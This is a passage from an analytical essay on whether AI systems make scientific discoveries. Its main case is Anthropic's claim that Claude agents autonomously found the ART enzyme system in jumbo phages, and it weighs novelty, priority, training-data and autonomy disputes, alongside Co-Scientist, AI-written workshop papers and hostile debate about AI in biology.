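Some scientists would object to scoring hypotheses as right or wrong. They judge a hypothesis by what it leads to, and a wrong one can lead to a useful discovery. In the 1960s, Barnett Rosenberg of Michigan State University passed an electric current through a culture of bacteria to see whether electric fields affect cell division. The bacteria stopped dividing because platinum from the electrodes had formed compounds that blocked cell division, not because of the field. This discovery led to cisplatin, which American regulators approved as a cancer drug in 1978.

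The objection is right that a false hypothesis can be valuable and that a hit rate is an incomplete measure of an AI system. But Rosenberg's mistake was useful because his team investigated the result until they found the real cause. If they had taken the first result as confirmation of their idea, they would have missed the drug. The objection therefore justifies testing more ideas but doesn't justify accepting weaker tests.

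The argument that wrong ideas can be fruitful is harder to apply to a machine that produces thousands of hypotheses. A laboratory can follow up only a few of them, and random ideas would sometimes lead to lucky accidents too. To show that an AI's wrong ideas are unusually fruitful, researchers would have to follow them for several years and compare the results with those from an equal number of human ideas, tested at the same cost.

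Failed predictions are useful when published. The programs Claude used to score its designs rated those against MBP almost as highly as designs against targets where many succeeded. Anthropic released the data on all 90 failures, so other groups can now use them to build scoring programs that identify hopeless designs before anyone pays to make them.

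## When a pattern found by AI counts as a discovery

When a laboratory tests whether a drug kills cells, somebody has already predicted the effect and decided what would count as success. A search through DNA databases can find something real that nobody predicted and nobody can explain. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced such a find on 23 September, along with the company's new biology laboratory. The company wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses, though it did not yet know what the system does. Critics mostly accept that the pattern exists but object to the word "discovered".

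### An enzyme, a virus and a row of repeats

To use a gene, a cell copies it from DNA into RNA, a similar but shorter-lived molecule, and usually builds a protein from the copy. Enzymes called reverse transcriptases copy RNA back into DNA. HIV needs one to insert its genes into human cells, and laboratories use them to detect RNA viruses. Bacteria often use them to defend against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

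CRISPR is another bacterial defence, which researchers adapted into a gene-editing tool. A natural CRISPR array is a row of short, nearly identical DNA sequences with a different stretch of DNA, called a spacer, between each pair. Many spacers are fragments that the bacterium's ancestors took from viruses. The cell copies the row into RNA, then cuts the RNA into short guides that each carry one spacer. In the best-known version, a protein called Cas9 picks up a guide and cuts DNA that matches it. Researchers edit genes by supplying their own guide.

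In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a family of enzymes that they named array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The enzymes occur in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes of more than 200,000 DNA letters. A partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. The arrays resemble CRISPR only in layout. Each unit is about 200 letters long, compared with about 60 in the CRISPR arrays of *E. coli*, and the arrays lack the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby.

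### How the agents came across it

Sequence databases hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years. Biologists search them with programs that look for features chosen in advance, so an unexpected feature goes unnoticed unless an expert happens to read that stretch of DNA. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could do some of that reading.

The agents, which ran on a model called Claude Mythos 5, had a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) presents the search as a funnel. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to review. Some news accounts, such as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic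 says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), rounded the last two figures to 3,500 candidates and 20 finalists. The run lasted 21.5 hours without human input. The "950 agents" in the headlines are 949 sessions, in which one agent typically carried out a task and another reviewed it.

An agent found ART while following a side lead. According to Constantin, it had opened the sequence next to an odd-looking enzyme and noted that repeats were visible "by eye". Before reporting the repeats, it counted them, looked for a match among known systems and searched the published research. Yoon and colleagues traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which supports their view that the model recognised the pattern directly from the DNA letters.

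Computers can find repeats easily, and biologists have had software for it since the 1990s. But somebody has to decide to run it on a particular stretch of DNA, and programs written to find CRISPR arrays usually expect much shorter units than ART's. The agents had no instruction to look for repeats, so the result is good evidence that a language model can notice something it wasn't asked to find. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, which a reader could estimate only by knowing how many of the 19 reports described something new and how many interesting loci the agents passed over.

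### What the experiments showed

| Claim about ART | Evidence in the September report |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences, which others can inspect |
| The phage's array gives rise to separate short RNAs | Laboratory tests and published data from infected bacteria |
| The enzyme can copy RNA into DNA | Its similarity to known reverse transcriptases, but no test |
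| The enzyme works on the array's RNAs | None |
| The system does a particular job for the phage | None |
| Researchers could use it to edit genes | None |

The RNA result is the strongest part of the experimental work, because an inert array would probably not produce plentiful RNA in distinct pieces. In other researchers' published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Even the longest array, with 21 units of about 200 letters, would fill only about 2 per cent of a jumbo phage's genome. The array is therefore unusually active at that point, but phages switch their genes on in waves, so a brief peak is less striking than sustained activity would be.

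Yoon and colleagues infer that a set of different RNAs guides the enzyme, as RNAs guide CRISPR proteins. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the September report contains no experiment in which the enzyme binds the RNA.

Anthropic also argued from resemblance. It wrote that only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. But the systems whose functions are known may be a biased sample, because biologists study systems that cut DNA far more than others. The word "copy" is also loose enough to cover what any working reverse transcriptase does.

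In November, Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, provided independent evidence. It made several ART enzymes in its automated laboratory and found that they were active on their own arrays. Keith Robison, who works at Ginkgo, reported the result in *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (Omics! Omics!, 2026) and put the cost at $14,000. He was also advertising the service that ran the tests, but Ginkgo had no obvious stake in whether Anthropic was right.

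Ginkgo's experiment fills one of the gaps by showing that the proteins are working enzymes, but it provides much less evidence about the array. Many reverse transcriptases will copy almost any RNA if they have a place to start, so an enzyme's activity on its own array means little unless the enzyme prefers that array to unrelated RNA. The YciO case shows that a reaction in a test tube may not be an enzyme's function in the cell. Anthropic's post, revised on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown.

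### Three meanings of discovery

MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese edition of an article by James O'Donnell, divides the path to a breakthrough into steps: finding an odd sequence, working out what it does, and getting it to do something useful. People call each of these a "discovery", but they can be far apart, as they were in the history of CRISPR.

If discovering means noticing a pattern that nobody has recorded, Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University discovered CRISPR in 1987. While sequencing an unrelated gene in *E. coli*, they found five evenly spaced copies of a 29-letter sequence next to it. Their paper ended by noting that "the biological significance of these sequences is not known". ART also meets this standard, provided that nobody had recorded it first. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*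 (2026), the Copenhagen researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that his unpublished doctoral work had already recorded it.

If discovering the repeats means establishing what they do, the discovery came about twenty years later. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe in the early 1990s and kept working on them. At first he thought they helped the cell share out its DNA when it divides. In 2002 Kira Makarova, Eugene Koonin and their colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health studied the genes beside the repeats and suggested that those genes repaired DNA. These were excellent biologists interpreting the sequences sensibly, but both ideas were wrong.

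In 2005 Mojica's group and two others reported a clue to the function of CRISPR: some of its spacers matched the DNA of viruses and other invaders. Mojica's team had compared about 4,500 spacers with sequence databases and found 88 that resembled a known sequence, about two thirds of which came from such invaders. Researchers at the food company Danisco ran the decisive experiment, published in 2007. They exposed a yoghurt bacterium to phages and found that the survivors had gained new spacers matching the phage. When they added or removed spacers, the bacterium's resistance changed accordingly. If a discovery requires this kind of experimental evidence of function, ART does not yet count as one.

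CRISPR became a useful tool later still. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could direct Cas9 to cut DNA of their choosing, and in 2013 several laboratories, including Feng Zhang's, used it in human cells. The 2020 Nobel Prize went to Charpentier and Doudna "for the development of a method for genome editing", which describes an invention more than a discovery. It would be odd to say that a natural system is discovered only when it becomes useful, because then nobody would have discovered the thousands of enzymes that have no commercial use.

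Requiring a known function is also too strict as a general rule. Wilhelm Röntgen called his rays X-rays because he didn't know what they were. In 1901 he received the first Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering them, eleven years before an experiment showed that they behave as waves. But he had spent weeks establishing how the rays behaved, including what they passed through and whether a magnet would bend them. The rays were also unexpected given the physics of the time, whereas genes with no known function are common, even in *E. coli*.

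ART is closer to Ishino's repeats than to Röntgen's rays. In September, a fair summary would have been "Claude found an unrecorded arrangement of genes and repeats in phages, and the array is active during infection". Anthropic's headline went further. It called the finding "a novel enzyme system", which suggests that the parts work together, and the evidence for that was their position side by side. Anthropic disclosed in the post that the function was unknown, so a careful reader could correct the impression. The technical report's abstract ends by claiming only that such agents can "initiate biological discoveries", and putting that claim in the title would have caused less trouble.

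### The case against the word

Lucas Harrington, who wrote that finding odd clusters of genes is often the easy part, was the lead author of a 2018 paper on Cas14 while he was a member of Doudna's laboratory. Cas14 is a family of very small CRISPR proteins found in DNA from microbes nobody had grown. His team also showed that the proteins cut single-stranded DNA when an RNA guide directs them, so he had met the standard he was applying to Anthropic.

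Zhang's laboratory at MIT set a similar standard in 2025 when it described TIGR-Tas, another set of repeat arrays that occurs largely in phages. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, the team searched for proteins with a part similar to the one Cas9 uses to grip its RNA guide. It then showed that the arrays encode guides and that some of the proteins can cut DNA in human cells. The September report on ART describes the repeats and the RNAs but no activity equivalent to the cutting.

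CRISPR's history mostly supports Harrington's view. Ishino's group noticed the repeats by accident, and explaining them took several laboratories two decades. Retrons, which are more closely related to ART, have a similar history. They are bacterial reverse transcriptases that come with their own piece of RNA. In 1984 biologists found the strange DNA that retrons produce, but researchers didn't show until 2020 that retrons defend bacteria against phages.

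Anthropic's choice of precedents is also a problem, because only CRISPR began as an unexplained pattern. The post also cites restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, and Taq polymerase, which copies DNA at high temperatures and made the PCR test possible. Biologists found restriction enzymes after seeing some bacteria resist phages that killed others, and they looked for a heat-proof enzyme in a bacterium because it lived in a hot spring. In both cases they knew the function before the sequence. CRISPR is also unusually well known for a pattern of its kind. *E. coli* has hundreds of copies of another short repeat, called REP, which biologists described in the 1980s. It has a modest role in how the cell handles its RNA and has not led to an industry.

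### The case for the word

The best reply to Harrington is that biologists already use "discovery" for this kind of result when people produce it. In 2023, Zhang's laboratory and its partners published a search algorithm that found 188 kinds of gene cluster linked to CRISPR. They tested four, of which two made small, precise cuts in DNA in human cells and another was unfamiliar enough to be classified as a new type, type VII. Live Science still counted all 188 in its headline, *188 new types of CRISPR revealed by algorithm*, without widespread objection from biologists.

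The comparison is imperfect because the 188 clusters were variations on a defence system that biologists understood, so a reader could guess roughly what the untested ones did. ART has no relative that anyone understands as a whole. Even so, if untested clusters count when a human team's algorithm finds them, it's hard to see why one found by a language model should count for nothing.

Robison defended Anthropic on similar grounds. Many of his own academic papers were purely computational, and the first of them reported more than 400 observations from bacterial sequences, which no laboratory could have checked individually. If biologists required an experiment for each such observation, most of what they know about microbial genes would remain unpublished. A published pattern is also useful to other researchers, who can test it, as Ginkgo did within two months.

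Zhang's verdict was favourable but restrained. According to the headline of Sina's *Claude自主发现类CRISPR新酶系统，但还不知道它能干什么* (2026), a Chinese report by the outlet DeepTech, he judged the system worth studying. That is high praise for a lead, coming from someone whose laboratory specialises in finding such systems. Harrington could agree without changing his mind, since calling something worth studying implies that it is not yet understood.

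Others were enthusiastic about the AI's role in the work. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian magazine that the work was a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own, although the enzyme system's usefulness was unclear. This is a sensible reason for interest, but it concerns the search rather than the finding. An ordinary result can be remarkable because of how someone reached it, as when a child solves a problem from a university textbook.

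O'Donnell objects to calling the machine the discoverer at all. He argues that new knowledge usually comes from many people working together with a growing stock of tools, yet AI companies insist that their systems make discoveries when they could present them as instruments, like microscopes. The microscope comparison isn't quite right, because an agent in this search decided where to look. Reuters was cautious in its report, which ran in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Asking whether the AI made a discovery combines a question about ART with a question about credit. People may dismiss the repeats because they doubt that Claude deserves the credit, or overrate them because the search impressed them, which is how the dispute came to treat the work as either a breakthrough or a failure.

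### Whether a generative model can discover anything

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, has raised a more general objection that would apply whatever the DNA showed. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions, so they have nothing to check their answers against. If he is correct, a language model can restate or recombine human knowledge, but a person has to recognise anything new.

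The objection is strongest against a model that answers a question once from memory, and weaker against an agent with tools. The agent that reported ART noticed the repeats, then counted them and compared them with known systems, which could have shown that its first impression was wrong. AlphaProof Nexus's solutions to open problems in mathematics are clearer counterexamples, because nobody had written those solutions for it to imitate.

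Sutton's point holds in a narrower form for biology. A database can show an agent that a pattern is there, but only an experiment can show what the pattern does. Human scientists do all the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes. In the ART search, people also reviewed the 19 reports. The agents noticed the pattern and could check it against a database, but they had no way to check whether it mattered.

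### Finding out what ART does

Researchers have done the missing work for another reverse transcriptase. It belongs to a family called DRT, which protects bacteria from phages. Zhang's laboratory reported the family in 2020 without explaining how most of its members work. In 2024 Samuel Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University worked out the mechanism of this one. According to the trade magazine GEN, the team first showed that the enzyme binds a piece of RNA from the neighbouring DNA and copies it. When a phage attacks, the cell makes more of these copies and turns them into double-stranded DNA. The new DNA contains a gene that did not exist in the bacterium's genome, and the protein it encodes stops the cell from growing, which keeps the phage from spreading.

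For ART, a laboratory would start by testing whether phages that lack the array, the partner gene or the enzyme infect bacteria less well than normal phages. Disabling the enzyme with a single mutation would make a better control than deleting its gene, because removing a whole gene can disturb its neighbours. The researchers would then collect the DNA made during infection and look for copies of the array's RNAs. The system might help the phage overcome the bacterium's defences or fight off a rival phage in the same cell. It might instead rewrite the phage's own genes, as a reverse transcriptase does in a phage that infects *Bordetella*, the group of bacteria that causes whooping cough among other diseases. That enzyme makes copying errors that alter the protein the phage uses to grip its host. Biologists found that system in 2002 because they had seen the phage switch hosts and wanted to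 know how.

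## Whether a finding was new, and how much of it the AI did

Finding out what ART does won't settle the rest of the dispute. Anthropic wrote that Claude had discovered the system "autonomously", which implies that nobody had found it before and that Claude did most of the work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen researcher, says his team already knew of the system, and he doubts that Claude found it without much human help. He could be right about one claim and wrong about the other, so each needs its own evidence.

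### What "new" can mean

Whether a finding is new depends on who might already have known it.

| Grade of novelty | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New to the AI | The finding was in neither the model's training data nor anything it read during the task | A record of both |
| New to the published record | No paper, preprint, thesis, patent or database entry describes it | A thorough search, under every name the thing might have |
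| New to the field | Nobody working on the subject knew it | No search can prove this, though a researcher who knew can disprove it |

An AI may work out something that was published decades ago, so the result is new only to the AI. The A-Lab's "novel" materials were new in roughly this sense.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website lists the problems, explained that he marked a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The literature search was useful, but Weil had presented the results as new solutions, and he deleted the post.

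Biologists have made similar complaints. Steven O'Reilly of the British company Alcyone Therapeutics told New Scientist in 2025 that the liver drugs Co-Scientist proposed were already well established as treatments for scarring. In laboratory tests, the drugs did work better than those Gary Peltz chose, so the system may have chosen well among known ideas without producing a new one.

Even a careful search can miss an earlier finding reported under a different name. Anthropic coined the term "array-associated reverse transcriptases", so searching for it won't turn up older accounts. A phage biologist might have described the repeats in a thesis or a supplementary table under another name.

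Showing that a finding is new to the AI is even harder. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, including preprints, theses and computer code, and the leading companies don't publish a full list of their training data. Asking the model doesn't help, because it can't reliably identify where its information came from. Dates help a little, because a result that first appeared after the developers stopped collecting data can't have come from that data. However, an agent with web access may still have read it during the task.

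Scientists paste unpublished drafts, data and half-formed ideas into chatbots. If a company trains its next model on those conversations, the model may later output one of those ideas for another user. A literature search wouldn't turn up the idea, so the lack of an earlier publication can't show that the AI originated it.

### Who saw the repeats first

Mestre first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a New York Times report by Carl Zimmer. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them when Anthropic announced ART. He told the Times that the team was "aware of these repeats more than one year ago". The Irish Times also ran the report, as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and according to a caption there, his team had been sharing its research with Claude.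 The team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, published by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

In October, Mestre told CNN, in an interview that Recul relays, that he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he said. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, he added that extensions had given Claude access to parts of his working environment, including Slack messages and his project folders on Google Drive. He said the overlap extended beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses.

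Mestre hasn't accused Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't demonstrate that it did, though some coverage raised the possibility of theft. He says he worries that the company used his team's information to train later models. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according to Newsroom America.

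Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system. It also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The company had already acknowledged in its announcement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It credits Claude with finding the array and the partner gene.

Its statement about transcripts is hard to judge from outside, because its policy has changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the company as writing in June 2024 that it had never trained its generative models on customers' data. In 2025 it changed the terms for consumer accounts so that, unless users opted out, it could train on their new chats and any old ones they resumed. Business and education accounts were excluded. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises such policies, opting out doesn't cover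 conversations that the company flags for a safety review or that users submit as feedback.

If Mestre's private account was a consumer account and he hadn't opted out, Anthropic's terms would have allowed it to train on his drafts. Its denial may still be accurate, for instance if the model used in the ART search wasn't trained on any consumer chats. But a scientist who reads only the policy would reasonably expect the drafts to have been used, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

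Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." He may have meant only the enzymes, which Anthropic agrees were already known. If he also meant the repeats, then ART was not new to the field, regardless of what happened to Mestre's drafts.

Scientists normally give priority, or credit for finding something first, to whoever publishes first. For example, the CRISPR researcher Virginijus Šikšnys of Vilnius University sent the journal Cell a paper in April 2012 showing that an RNA guide directs Cas9 to cut DNA, and the journal rejected it without review. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their own version in June, his appeared elsewhere in September, and they later won the Nobel Prize without him. By the same convention, Anthropic's team has priority for the array, even if everything Mestre says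 about his dates is true.

The convention assumes that neither group used the other's unpublished work. A reviewer who takes an idea from a manuscript commits misconduct. A language model could also pass on an idea from an unpublished manuscript without anyone at the company knowing, and rules about what people knowingly do don't suit that case well.

### What would settle it

Mestre could establish his dates without Anthropic's help, because Google Drive keeps dated versions of documents and Slack messages are dated. An independent biologist could check when his drafts first mentioned the repeats and whether they also described the partner gene.

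Proof that Mestre was first would not show that Claude learned from him. He says that most of the genomic data behind his work came from public databases. Two groups that searched such databases and found the same real system would naturally report the same genes in the same viruses. Shared arbitrary details, such as the same mistaken gene boundary or the same unusual grouping of the enzymes, would be better evidence that Claude drew on his work.

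Anthropic could check whether his account allowed its data to be used for training, and could search the model's training data for "jumbotron" and for passages from his drafts. An outside auditor would have to run or watch the search, because the company has a stake in the result.

Researchers could also repeat the ART search with a model that can't have had access to his drafts, such as one from another developer. If that model also found the repeats, a leak would not be needed to explain the original result. A failure would mean little, because the second model might just be weaker. The original agent's record is helpful because it reads like an independent find, but it isn't decisive. A model that had picked up a hint about jumbo phages might have been more likely to look there, and its record would look the same.

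Independent discovery is the more likely explanation on present evidence. The repeats are visible to anyone who reads that stretch of DNA, the agents were searching for this class of enzyme, and nobody has produced evidence of a leak. An audit could still change that judgement, and it would take much less work than finding out what ART does.

### Google's two-day hypothesis

A case from 2025 is a better test of novelty because the scientists who posed the question already had an unpublished answer. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Penadés's group wanted to know how one family of these stretches, cf-PICIs,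 had got into many bacterial species. Its experiments showed that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and combine them with tails from various phages, which lets them enter various hosts.

Before publishing, the group asked Co-Scientist the same question. Two days later the system returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top one matched the group's answer. The BBC reported that AI had taken two days to solve a problem that took scientists years. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

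However, the group had already published part of the answer in a 2023 paper in Cell Host & Microbe. Its title stated that these elements steal phage tails "to spread in nature". New Scientist pointed out in March 2025 that Co-Scientist had been working with that paper. When the researchers wrote it, they thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés agreed that the pieces were already in print, "but in different bits", and credited the system with putting them together.

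The full hypothesis was therefore unpublished, but his group already knew it. The AI already had most of the ingredients, and the remaining inference was fairly short. If the elements borrow tails, and tails determine which species a phage can enter, then different tails would let the elements enter different species. The specialists had the same ingredients but did not make this inference at first, because they had assumed a limit that turned out not to exist. An enthusiast can fairly say that the AI did what a good colleague from outside the field would do. A sceptic can answer that the scientists had already done much of the work by choosing a question that had a definite answer close to a paper they supplied.

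The comparison of two days with several years is misleading, because the years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis to be true. Penadés made the more careful claim that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work. He also told the BBC that the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now pursuing it. That hypothesis is a better candidate for a new idea, although it came without the confirmation that made the top one famous.

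This case is a better test than ART in one respect. The question and the correct answer both existed before the system ran, so nobody could decide afterwards what would count as success. But one success can't show how often the system would recover an unpublished result. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the exercise with dozens of laboratories that have findings in press and count the failures.

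### Who made the choices

Autonomy is the share of research choices that the AI made without human direction. A reader can estimate it by asking who chose the question, the data and the filters that removed candidates, who interpreted the results, and who wrote them up. The answers for ART are mixed.

| Choice | Who made it for ART |
|---|---|
| Question | Anthropic's scientists, who asked for new reverse transcriptase systems |
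| Data | The scientists, who supplied a database of proteins already sorted into clusters |
| Filters | Agents, until 19 reports remained, and then human reviewers |
| Interpretation | An agent noticed the array and judged it unusual, and the scientists directed the later analysis |
| Write-up | Agents wrote the 19 reports, and six Anthropic scientists are the authors of the technical report |

In its announcement, Anthropic credited Claude with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". It added that their "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". In the technical report, however, the same scientists write that after the search, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

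The announcement is accurate about the search but not about the project as a whole. People also directed an analysis and chose ART from many reports, which is neither prompting nor laboratory work. Dario Amodei's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny, that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely" fits the technical report better.

Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that Claude received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already processed, so it was searching an area that people had chosen. He would call the result AI-assisted research even if Claude reached it independently of his work. He has a point about the narrow problem, because biologists already knew that reverse transcriptases in bacteria and phages often come with unusual RNAs, as retrons do. A specialist would expect a search there to turn up something. Anthropic also says that it built a single team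 to do everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so some of that team's judgement may have entered the model before anyone wrote a prompt.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out to CNN that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the AI more credit, because an agent had taken a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. Both descriptions fit the table, since Finkelstein is describing who set up the search and Sudre is describing what happened during it.

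The best defence of Anthropic's wording is a comparison with doctoral students, whose supervisors routinely give them a question and a dataset. If a student had found the repeats, biologists would credit the student, even if the supervisor had chosen the topic and helped with the analysis afterwards. It seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But nobody would call the student's project autonomous. The word "autonomous" matters because readers use it to predict how quickly more finds will follow. If Claude needed only a prompt, a company could make more finds by buying more computing power. If it needed senior biologists to choose where to look and which of the 19 reports to pursue, the number of such biologists would limit the pace.

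Some choices matter more than others, so counting them can't show how autonomous the work was. The decision to search among reverse transcriptases probably shaped the result more than a hundred decisions about code. Changing one human choice at a time would give a better estimate. Anthropic could run the same agents with a vaguer brief, such as "find something unusual in phage DNA", and have outside biologists compare the reports without knowing which brief produced them. If the vaguer search did about as well, the scientists' direction mattered little.

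### AI-written papers that passed peer review

Makers of AI scientists have claimed more autonomy for them in computer science, where an agent can run its own experiments. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, the AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted.

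Judged by the list of choices, the system had much more freedom than the ART agents. Sakana gave it a broad topic that suited the workshop, and the system proposed the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments, interpreted the results and wrote the text. But Sakana's staff chose which three manuscripts to submit from a larger number it had produced, so the one success in three submissions partly reflects their selection. The system's own success rate could be much lower.

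The standard for acceptance was also lower than "passed peer review" may suggest. Sakana estimated that ICLR workshops accept 60 to 70 per cent of submissions and the main conference 20 to 30 per cent, and it judged that none of its three papers met its own standard for the main conference. The accepted paper reported that a training technique had failed to help, which suited a workshop devoted to disappointing results. Sakana also disclosed embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited a well-known kind of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 publication.

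Autoscience, a startup, announced in the same month that papers by its system, Carl, had passed double-blind review for a short-paper track at ICLR workshops. According to the company, staff intervened during the research, telling Carl at certain stages whether to continue or stop, to save computing power. They also tidied up references and formatting, and passed text between Carl and models it couldn't reach directly. The last two jobs are clerical, but stopping an unpromising project is one of a researcher's most consequential decisions. A system that relies on people to make that decision has not shown that it can tell a good line of research from a bad one.

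Reviewers see only the finished paper, so acceptance is evidence about its quality but almost no evidence about how many projects were abandoned in producing it. A system's developers could supply that number by submitting every paper it completes, or a random sample, and reporting how many reviewers reject.

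## Criticism, hostility and what a hostile debate costs

Outsiders judging AI-driven biology depend on the developers and scientists involved to report honestly how many attempts failed and how much of the work an AI did. Those developers and scientists are less likely to be honest if they expect colleagues to attack them for it, so hostility can damage the evidence.

A toxic discussion, as the term is used here, attacks people's motives or the group they belong to instead of their evidence, which discourages honest reporting. Rudeness alone doesn't make a discussion toxic. A reviewer who calls an analysis incompetent but points to the faulty step has given the authors something to fix. If a reviewer politely writes that nobody should bother with work from a company laboratory, the authors can't answer that by improving their analysis. Asking what the target of a criticism could do to answer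 it helps distinguish useful criticism from toxic criticism.

### Statements from both camps

Some of the harshest remarks in this dispute could be answered with evidence. Robert Palgrave's "novice" verdict on the A-Lab's X-ray analysis was insulting, but it referred to particular fits to the data, and the Berkeley group could answer by redoing them. Lucas Harrington's criticism of ART was also blunt, but Anthropic could answer it by experiment.

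Mark Ziemann and Irene Kaplow both worry that biologists use AI tools they don't understand, but Kaplow's criticism is easier to check. Ziemann (2026), an Australian bioinformatician, was commenting on a meme on the social network Mastodon when he wrote that a biologist with AI is "using a rocket launcher in a crowded room" and probably doesn't know how to work it. The remark was mild by the standards of social media, but it judges a whole group and leaves a biologist who has used AI carefully no way to reply. Kaplow, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that AlphaGenome was trained only on human and mouse data and does worse on other species, yet some of her colleagues still use it on them.

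Ziemann's best-known work is as specific as Kaplow's complaint. In 2016 he and two colleagues showed that Excel had garbled gene names in about a fifth of genomics papers with gene lists in Excel files, for example by turning the gene SEPT2 into a date. Authors could correct their files, and the committee that names human genes later renamed some of the genes most at risk.

One article can criticize both the work and the people who did it. Steven Salzberg's objections to DNA models are specific enough to test, even where he is mistaken. He also suggests that the models' makers know too little genetics to see their own errors, but his argument would be no weaker without that remark.

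Enthusiasts attack motives as well. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, and took it offline after three days. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers had caught it inventing papers and sometimes crediting them to real scientists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it" and added "Happy?", treating people who had documented serious errors as pranksters.

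The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in a 2023 manifesto, where he called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Delaying a useful medicine does cause deaths, but by his reasoning a biologist who asks for one more control experiment could be an accomplice. The accusation of murder also conflicts with his statement that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people.

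### Why the argument turns hostile

Much of the trouble starts with the word "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that it can refer to a method, a single model, an application, a network of data centres or an imagined future machine, and that speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. In their climate example, the programs that help most with climate modelling and materials science are mostly small and predictive, while large language models drive the building of data centres. Yet executives defend the data centres by promising that "AI" will fix the climate.

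In biology, someone who says that AI has transformed the field is probably thinking of AlphaFold, and someone who says that it produces rubbish may be thinking of papers written by chatbots. Both can be right, but each hears the other deny something obvious and may conclude that the other is dishonest. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that people use the word "intelligence" both for what the systems achieve and for what they lack. *The AI Conundrum*, a 2025 blog post, adds that confirmation bias plays a part, because people who already have a story about AI can easily find examples that support it.

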